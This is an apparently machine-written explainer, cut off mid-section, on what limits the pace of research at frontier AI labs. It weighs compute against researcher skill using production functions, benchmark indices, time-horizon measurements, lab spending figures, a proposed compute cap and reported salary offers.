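# What determines the pace of research at frontier AI labs

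## How a frontier lab does research and how its pace is measured

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each uses computing power ("compute"), the work of its researchers and a great deal of money to build better models. People who study or work in these labs disagree about what limits the pace of research. Some point to compute, others to the skill of the researchers or the hours of attention they can give, and others to the way a lab organises itself or to pressure from rivals.

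The disagreement over whether staff time or chips limit research matters more now that AI models do a large share of the labs' own work. Cheap machine labour should speed everything up if staff time was the constraint, but it will mostly be held up waiting for chips if they were. No lab publishes full figures on its spending, staffing and results, so both sides argue from partial disclosures, economic models and evidence from other fields.

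### From an idea to a trained model

Little public data breaks AI research down by task. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, roughly divides the work between two jobs that overlap a good deal. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide who gets compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets.

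In a hypothetical example, a researcher suspects that the lab's models would learn faster if the training text contained fewer near-duplicate pages. The idea then goes through roughly six steps.

1. Proposal. The researcher decides that this idea deserves a test and that a dozen others do not. The input is research taste: skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth doing and which results to trust. It costs some hours of thought and almost no compute.
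2. Code. Someone writes the filter and the script that trains a model on the filtered text. The input is engineering labour, human or machine. At Anthropic it is now mostly machine: Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Machine labour uses compute too, since the agents run on chips.
3. Small experiment. The lab trains two small models, one on the filtered text and one on the old text, and compares them. The input is experiment compute, meaning computing power for testing research ideas, as distinct from the final training of a model or serving customers.
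4. Judgement. The filtered model comes out slightly better. That might be a real gain, or luck in the random starting point, or a sign that the test missed whatever the filter threw away. The inputs are taste again and researcher attention, the limited hours in which people can direct work, judge results and make decisions.
5. Larger test. Gains on small models can vanish on big ones, so the lab repeats the comparison at a larger scale. The input is experiment compute again, in much bigger amounts, which is why few ideas get this far.
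6. Inclusion in a full training run. The filter becomes part of the recipe for the next model. The input is training compute, the computing power that trains the models a lab builds for use, along with the money behind it and a decision by someone senior enough to risk it.

Results that look excellent in a small experiment can fail in a larger test. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

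Most ideas that survive testing are small. Anthropic describes the usual work as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It says ideas on the level of the Transformer (the design behind current language models) arrive years apart. If that is right, a lab's pace depends mainly on how quickly it can repeat this cycle and how many ideas it can pursue at once. Speeding up one step may then do little for the overall pace. For example, if an agent writes the filter in ten minutes instead of two days, the small models still take just as long to train.

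### Experiments, methods and capability

Research throughput is the amount of useful research a lab completes per unit of time. Nobody has a direct measure of it, so people quote other numbers, which can change differently from throughput.

Activity, such as experiments completed or code written, is the easiest thing to count. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but warns that overall progress probably won't increase as much because research has many possible bottlenecks. A lab that doubles its experiments by testing its second-best ideas as well as its best ones will not learn twice as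 much.

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that they reach the same capability with less compute. The near-duplicate filter would be an example if it worked. Failed experiments don't directly add to this progress, however many a lab runs, but one good idea can add a lot.

Overall capability is how good the finished models are. It depends on both methods and training compute, so a lab can raise it without algorithmic progress by buying more chips and training a bigger model. A lab can also make algorithmic progress and use it to build a cheaper model that is no more capable than the last one. These measures are easy to confuse. A sequel that OpenAI published in November under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), lists lines of code, research experiments and a capabilities index together as "outputs", though only the index concerns how good the models are.

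Effective compute combines chips and methods into one figure by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better methods. Suppose a lab trained last year's model with 100 units of compute. This year it uses 300 units, and its new methods need half as much compute as the old ones to reach any given result. Effective compute is then 300 × 2 = 600 units, so the new model should be about as good as one trained with last year's methods on 600 units. Effective compute has grown sixfold, with chips contributing a factor of three and methods a factor of two.

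In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute a lab needs for a given capability. They note that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a method that saves compute on a tiny model may save more or less on a huge one. The multiplication in the example above assumes the saving is the same at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency at the labs themselves among the biggest unknowns.

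### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers measure capability with standard tests called benchmarks. Once every good model scores near 100% on a benchmark, it no longer ranks them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale. The resulting score is called the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI.

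The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only benchmark scores and not release dates or compute. It then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

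A score of 150 therefore means nothing by itself, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* advises readers to compare slopes. If the line through successive models gets twice as steep, progress on the index is twice as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, used the index this way to estimate that Anthropic's recent progress was roughly twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's post on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that, in tests on synthetic data, the method reliably detects a twofold speedup within two to three months.

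"Twice as steep" only makes sense if a point represents the same size step everywhere on the scale, as Epoch intends. That equal spacing depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the S-shaped curve in the formula. If real benchmarks follow other shapes, ten points near the top may be a bigger or smaller step than ten points near the bottom. This might invalidate a claim about acceleration, though the ordering of models would mostly stay the same.

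The index also has the faults of the tests it is built from. Developers can train towards benchmarks or publish only their best scores, though Epoch runs some tests itself to reduce these problems. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three metrics that showed a speedup were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where labs can train intensively because a computer can check the answers. A high index score also does not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

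### METR's time horizon

METR measures models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. Task length is the working time a skilled human would need, and the model itself usually takes much less.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of software, machine learning and security tasks, and takes an average of the successful times. It runs each model several times on the same tasks. Then it fits a curve for the chance of success p on a task that takes a human time t:

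log(p / (1 − p)) = u − v · log₂(t)

The numbers u and v describe the model. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(u/v). The 50% is an average over uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

According to Anthropic, time horizons have lately doubled roughly every four months, after earlier doubling every seven. The recent rate amounts to eightfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate. In March 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half. By May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the top of what METR's tasks could then measure. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,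 Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks and reported that the rapid improvement was continuing.

The human times are the least reliable part of METR's time-horizon estimates. In the version of the test that METR used for most of 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), and many of the other times were experts' estimates. METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times throughout the calculation and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time, which measures pace, is therefore more reliable than the horizons. It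 could still be off if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which remains an open question.

A steady doubling time for AI time horizons need not mean steady progress in underlying ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for AI, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

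METR's time horizons are hard to apply to research mainly because of the kind of task they measure. The tasks come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, and a newcomer can do them without knowing the project. Much of the research cycle, especially proposing work and judging results, is different. The November update added some open-ended work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A lab whose agents have very long time horizons could therefore still depend on people to decide what the agents do.

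### Production functions

Economists describe the relation between inputs and output with a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of the inputs. For a lab, let Y be useful research, L research labour and E experiment compute. (A fuller version would separate researchers' attention from engineering work, and would count the compute that agents use.)

The best-known form is the Cobb-Douglas function:

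Y = B · L^a · E^(1−a)

B is a constant that sets the scale, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Whatever the mix of labour and compute, 1% more labour gives about a% more research, and 1% more compute gives about (1 − a)% more. Enough of one input can make up for almost any shortage of the other.

That is a strong assumption, and the constant-elasticity function, or CES, relaxes it:

Y = B · [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

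The new quantity σ is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour. A lab that wants the same research at the lowest cost will then raise its ratio of labour to compute by σ%. In symbols:

σ = (% change in L/E) ÷ (% change in the price of E relative to L)

The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. As σ approaches 0, the lab can use its inputs only in fixed proportions, like one driver per lorry, and output is limited by whichever input runs out first. Whether σ for AI research is above or below 1 is disputed.

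### When one input binds

A binding limit is an input that would speed progress if a lab had more of it, while more of the other inputs would do little. For example, if a lab has 20 researchers who can each design 10 experiments a week, but its cluster can run only 120 of those 200 experiments, the cluster is the binding limit.

If the lab must use its inputs in fixed proportions, it completes the smaller of the two numbers, 120 experiments a week. One more researcher raises the number of designs to 210, but the lab still completes 120 and the queue grows. Ten per cent more compute, however, adds 12 experiments a week. Compute remains the limit until the cluster can run 200 a week, after which staff become the limit and extra chips sit idle.

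Now suppose the lab follows a Cobb-Douglas function with a = 0.5, scaled so that its present output is also 120. Adding one researcher increases labour by 5%, which multiplies output by the square root of 1.05, to about 123. Y has to stand for useful research here, counted in units of today's average experiment, because the cluster has not grown. The extra three units come from using the same cluster better, since more researchers can choose experiments more carefully, shrink them, catch bugs before they waste a run, and get more out of each result. The argument about σ is mainly about whether researchers can keep doing this as their number grows.

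Adding one researcher cannot settle that argument, because σ makes little difference to the effect of a small change. It matters enormously when the change is large, as it might be if AI agents multiplied a lab's labour while its cluster stayed the same size. The table uses the same starting point and equal weights on labour and compute throughout.

| How inputs combine | Labour × 1.05 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
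|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 123 | 218 | 238 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 123 | 379 | 1,200 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 123 | 520 | 3,630 |

If σ is 0.5, adding labour cannot raise output above 240, twice the starting level, but if σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Two people who agree about everything a lab does today can therefore expect very different results from automated research if they assume different values of σ.

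Besides compute and labour in general, one particular kind of work can limit the pace of research. If the 20 researchers can properly judge only 90 results a week, then judging is the binding limit, and neither a bigger cluster nor a faster coding agent helps much. Anthropic expects something similar with code, where human review becomes the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A lab that relieves one shortage will usually run into another fairly soon.

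### Ideas get harder to find

Even a lab with no binding limit faces diminishing returns, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues describe this with a model from the economist Charles Jones, in which the growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β. Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour, λ sets how much extra labour helps, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, a lab that has doubled the efficiency of its methods needs twice the labour to keep improving them by the same percentage each year. Economists have found that steady progress took ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of AI software point the same way. AI research is unusual because better models can supply some of the extra labour. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this feedback would sustain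 an acceleration on its own if each additional point on the ECI raised research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reported gains, they roughly estimate 9% per point for the period since coding agents appeared, and they think the figure has been rising.

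## The case that compute sets the pace

Deep learning, the method behind current AI models, is mostly experimental. Theory rarely settles whether a new training method will work, so researchers train a model with it and look at the results, which takes chips and time. Coming up with ideas is easy by comparison. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews by the research organisation Forethought, one lab researcher said that experiments are already backlogged waiting for compute, which would mean that compute is what limits the pace of research.

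The backlog would clear quickly if small experiments always predicted the results of large ones, because a lab could then test almost everything on tiny models. But some methods only pay off at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might be 1.1 times as efficient as the ordinary design in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A lab that tested it only at the small scale could easily dismiss the gain as noise. The larger run takes 100,000 times as much compute, so a lab can afford it for very few ideas. (Davidson guesses that such methods would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop in which AI speeds up AI research.)

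AI agents have added a second argument for the compute view. Agents run on chips, so a lab with more chips gets more research labour as well as more experiments. Parrack (2026) makes this argument about countries in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, saying that the US has about nine times China's AI compute and that this should increasingly become an advantage in speed and manpower as AI improves. A lab short of labour would therefore also want more chips, so the compute view no longer depends on experiments being the bottleneck.

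### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies, and it published the interviews a year later. The interviewees imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the cognitive labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on extra, free compute.

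Most of the five said the running time of experiments would be the main remaining limit on progress. They still expected a large speed-up, but far less than 900-fold.

| Interviewee | Speed-up of one large past project | Normal progress, and how long it would take | Implied speed-up of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
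| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises these answers as 2 to 20 times, though the first interviewee's three-year estimate is slightly lower. A Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labour and compute would turn 900 times the labour into 30 times the research, which is more than any of the five interviewees estimated.

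The interviewees disagreed most about how much more a lab could learn from the same chips. Forethought asked about several ways to learn more, such as avoiding bugs, designing experiments better and running them at the smallest useful scale. The fifth interviewee thought smaller scales would speed up experimental work by 15% to 20%, while the third thought they would speed it up tenfold. The fifth guessed that allocating people and chips better would give a 5% speedup, and the third guessed somewhere between 10 and 100 times. One interviewee argued that good researchers already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought a few experiments account for most of the value, so a lab with abundant labour could run more of the best kind.

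The answers also depended on the size of the experiment. Writing the code is usually the slowest part of a small experiment, so cheap labour would let a lab run many more of them. In large experiments, the run itself takes longest, and researchers have usually removed most of the bugs at smaller scales first. Small experiments can't always replace large ones. One interviewee said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not improve GPT-2 at all, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

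Some useful work needs little compute. One interviewee said that talent limits fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model for a particular job, more than compute does. The same person expected that with abundant labour, people would find better prompts and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. A lab could therefore lack both the compute to test new architectures and the people to improve models after their initial training.

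Five people's guesses about an imaginary company are weak evidence for any particular number. Forethought found the interviewees through its own professional networks, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Their emphasis on compute is more interesting because they had no obvious leaning towards slow forecasts. The scenario also assumes free compute for the AI copies. A real lab would have to take those chips from other uses, so the same number of agents would probably speed up research less.

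### How labs spend their compute

Labs' budgets show how much they rely on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which includes both experiments and training, went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of its models. It also compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs were a small share of R&D compute spending at all three. Its explanation for OpenAI, which is close to the compute view, is that a company at the frontier faces many plausible research directions and has to spend heavily to find out which ones work at scale.

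These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation may differ. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than long training runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments can buy fewer operations.

The clearest recent figures on the division between research and serving customers are for Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI, using press reports of the company's near-final projections, estimates its total expenses at about $9.7 billion. Of that, $4.1 billion went to R&D compute and $2.7 billion to serving customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered everything else, including salaries. Epoch could not separate out staff costs, but even if all of that remainder had gone to researchers, Anthropic would have spent about 40% more on research compute than on research staff.

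High spending on compute doesn't by itself show that compute is the binding limit. A lab that can buy compute and labour freely should shift money between them until an extra dollar adds as much research in either. High spending on compute then means that compute contributes a lot to research, but it doesn't mean that more staff would be useless. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, the exponent on labour equals its share of the research budget, which on the Anthropic figures is at most about 0.4, so 10% more labour would give up to 4% more research. This calculation assumes that a lab can hire as many good researchers as it wants at the going wage, which people who stress skill would dispute.

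Prices are more direct evidence that chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, and gives Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on compute in 2025. Much of this demand came from customers, however, so this evidence shows that the companies wanted more chips, but not how many their researchers would have got.

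### Longer waits for more compute

If compute sets the pace, research will slow when compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI argued from mid-2025 figures that this would happen soon. Investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They pay for a smaller step, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and decide on the next step. As the steps get bigger, each takes longer to complete.

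| A lab's investment in compute | What it has to do | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | About 2 years |
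| About $300 billion | Have an advanced chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and this was growing about 2.2 times a year. If continued, that trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer waits would delay it to about 2035. Experiments might suffer before final training does. Epoch thought labs could keep increasing the compute in their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total, which would leave less for testing ideas.

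Companies can reduce the delays. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, rather than the more typical one to two years, and a company can apply for permits before it has the money. Epoch still expected a slowdown, though possibly a milder one.

A slowdown in compute growth hadn't arrived by late 2026. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Chips also improved, and Epoch estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by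 4x per year*. Forecasts of a slowdown have been premature before. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the compute of a famous 2012 model, and warned that the slowdown might already have begun.

Epoch's 2026 article gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, partly by taking a larger share of it. Together they had perhaps 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can only grow as fast as the whole industry. To keep quadrupling, they would then need spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double each year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible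 only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly than fourfold, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop at that point, since a lab can keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute. The size of the slowdown would depend on how well researchers can make up for the missing chips.

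### Researchers who worried more about talent

Most AI researchers have not put compute first when asked. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed more than 500 people in the United States for CSET in 2022. Thinking of their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43% had not rejected any project because of compute in the previous two years.

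About three quarters of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. When asked what had driven the past decade's progress, 59% strongly agreed that compute had, a larger share than for any other factor. For the next decade, that share fell to 40%, behind better algorithms at 53%.

Frontier labs could easily be different. Of the 410 people who completed the survey, 67% worked in universities and 29% in industry. The industry group, which Gelles and colleagues drew from people with AI job titles and technical staff at AI start-ups, reported using about as many GPU-hours as the academics did. That would be very surprising in a sample of frontier-lab researchers. The top category for a respondent's most compute-intensive project was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours", and so few people chose it that Gelles and colleagues had to merge it with the category below.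 At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, enough to use 500,000 GPU-hours in about 18 minutes.

In CSET's sample, the people who used the most compute worried the most about getting enough, and they more often chose it as their top budget priority. This fits the idea that compute becomes the limit as research gets closer to the frontier. It might also be because people who expect to have few chips choose problems that don't need many. One respondent described doing this and said there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was holding back progress towards more general models, but say this affected only a small minority of researchers.

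The questions about importance also don't show what limits research. Talent can be essential to every successful project in a lab that already has so much of it that more would add little. The question about doubling the budget is more useful, because it concerns what people would want next. But a university group with five members and a lab with thousands may reasonably give opposite answers. The survey is good evidence that compute did not limit most AI research in 2022, but it provides little evidence about the few companies with the largest clusters.

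Developers with far less compute than the leaders pose another difficulty for the compute view. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, but Epoch AI points out that such labs can partly compensate by using chips more efficiently. They can also skip some costly experiments by learning from the leaders what works.

### A cap on compute for capabilities research

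People who want to slow AI development have started to focus on limiting compute. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a way to do this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. The companies would then move compute from capabilities research to uses such as serving customers and safety research.

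Under the proposal, capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running the AI agents that help with either. A capped lab therefore could not replace experiments with unlimited work by AI agents. In an illustrative disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for customers, and another 2% for customers whose conversations feed back into training. After the reallocation, capabilities work takes 20% in total and customers get 51%.

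Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments and companies to use the time to set up something more lasting. The delay is relative to a very fast forecast. A week earlier, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had predicted that without a deliberate slowdown, AI would probably reach the level of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" during 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

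A delay of about a year is plausible. Reducing capabilities work from 66% of the lab's compute to 15% cuts its compute by a factor of 4.4. If the lab's total compute quadruples every year, 15% of the total will equal 66% of the original total after about 13 months. The lab would therefore stay about 13 months behind where it would otherwise have been, at least in compute.

The lag depends heavily on the starting figures. A lab that now uses 40% of its compute on capabilities work would fall behind by only eight or nine months. If total compute only doubled each year, the lag for the 66% lab would be more than two years, so a cap would cause a longer delay if Epoch is right that growth will slow. Extra revenue could offset some of the lag, because a lab that gives more compute to its customers will probably earn more and could spend the money on more chips.

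A cap also has to be enforceable. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could do forbidden research on chips that nobody effectively monitors, a problem for almost any restriction on AI research. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a lab with a 15% cap could be using 21%. Some research is also hard to classify, because safety work can make models more capable. Anthropic has moved part of the way towards disclosure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three things the company wants the public to be able to track, and says the company plans to give outside evaluators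 access to its internal data.

One alternative to a compute cap is a deployment lag, which makes labs use older models for their research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo consider a cap about as good or slightly better, because it slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect in the long term. They would ideally combine the two.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that moves compute to safety research. Taking that compute from capabilities research delays each new capability, while taking it from customers does not. The model thus assumes the compute view's claim that fewer chips for research means later results.

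The one-year estimate also depends on that assumption, and on researchers being unable to make up most of the loss. Under one formula that treats labour and compute as complements, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. But a capped lab would need a much smaller speedup to cancel a 4.4-fold cut. Forethought's third interviewee thought that abundant labour could make experimental work ten times faster by running it at smaller scales. If a capped lab's staff could achieve even a modest part of that by choosing their experiments better, the delay would be well under a year.

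## The case that researchers' skill and judgement set the pace

A lab that can't get more chips can still learn more from the ones it has, if its researchers choose better experiments. People who think skill sets the pace can accept that experiments are slow and compute is scarce, but they argue that scarcity makes research taste more important, both in choosing ideas to test and in judging the results.

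### Two teams with the same cluster

Suppose two teams have identical clusters and each runs 100 small experiments, one per idea. Five of the first team's ideas are real improvements, compared with ten of the second team's. If each improvement makes training 2% more efficient and the gains multiply, training becomes about 10% more efficient for the first team and about 22% for the second. The first team could catch up by running 200 experiments, but it would need twice the compute and another 100 ideas as good as its first 100.

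That example assumes the experiments are always right, but small ones can be wrong. Suppose a small test flags 80% of real improvements and 10% of useless ideas. Every flagged idea then goes to a larger test, which is always right but uses 20 times as much compute. A third team has no better ideas than the first, but it reads its small tests more carefully, so only 2% of its useless ideas go on to the larger test. The table gives averages, and one unit of compute is the amount used by one small experiment.

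| Team | Real improvements in 100 ideas | Ideas sent to a larger test | Improvements found | Compute per improvement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 13.5 | 4 | 93 |
| Second: better ideas | 10 | 17 | 8 | 55 |
| Third: better reading of results | 5 | 5.9 | 4 | 55 |

With these invented numbers, a lab can find each improvement with about 40% less compute by either choosing better ideas or interpreting results better.

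In the production functions described earlier, hiring more researchers raises L, but choosing better experiments is more like raising E, because researchers learn as much from each run as they would from several ordinary ones. The skill view could therefore be right even if labour and compute are complements. A lab that is short of chips might gain little from a hundred more average researchers but a lot from one excellent researcher.

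A team with a 5% success rate can improve it at most 20-fold, and one of Forethought's interviewees thought good researchers already choose well. A high success rate can also mean that a team only tries small, safe changes. Labs don't publish their success rates, so outsiders can't tell whether teams differ twofold, tenfold or hardly at all. Many of them instead use what companies pay for people as a substitute measure.

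### What companies have offered for researchers

The largest offers came from Meta, which set up a new AI lab in the summer of 2025. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites a New York Times report that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, got $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year. Meta first offered him half that, according to Particle.news' *Meta Lands AI Prodigy for $250M as Top Researcher Rejects $1.5B Offer*. Fortune (2025) put the package for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large language models, at over $200 million.

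The largest and most doubtful figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, repeated by Entrepreneur, that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned Meta down, then joined it a few months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Meta also disputed reports of $300 million packages. But *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that OpenAI began paying its staff more after losing people to Meta, which suggests that the offers were large even if the published numbers are wrong.

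The competition for researchers continued in 2026. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that in June Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Shares in Google's parent company fell more than 5% in a day in response, a loss of at least $225 billion, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Alphabet Loses Billions in Market Value*. Investors were also worried about competition in AI more generally, so the fall is a poor measure of the two researchers' value.

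In China, pay rose for ordinary researchers as well as stars. The 华尔街见闻 article *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* quotes an employee at a large company who said a typical algorithm researcher now expected at least 2 million yuan a year (a little under $300,000), up from 1 million the year before. A handful of people at each company earned over 100 million yuan.

### Why high pay might not mean a faster lab

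If companies pay researchers according to what they contribute, skill must vary enormously. Deitke's package averages $62.5 million a year, about 180 times the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Epoch AI puts at around $350,000.

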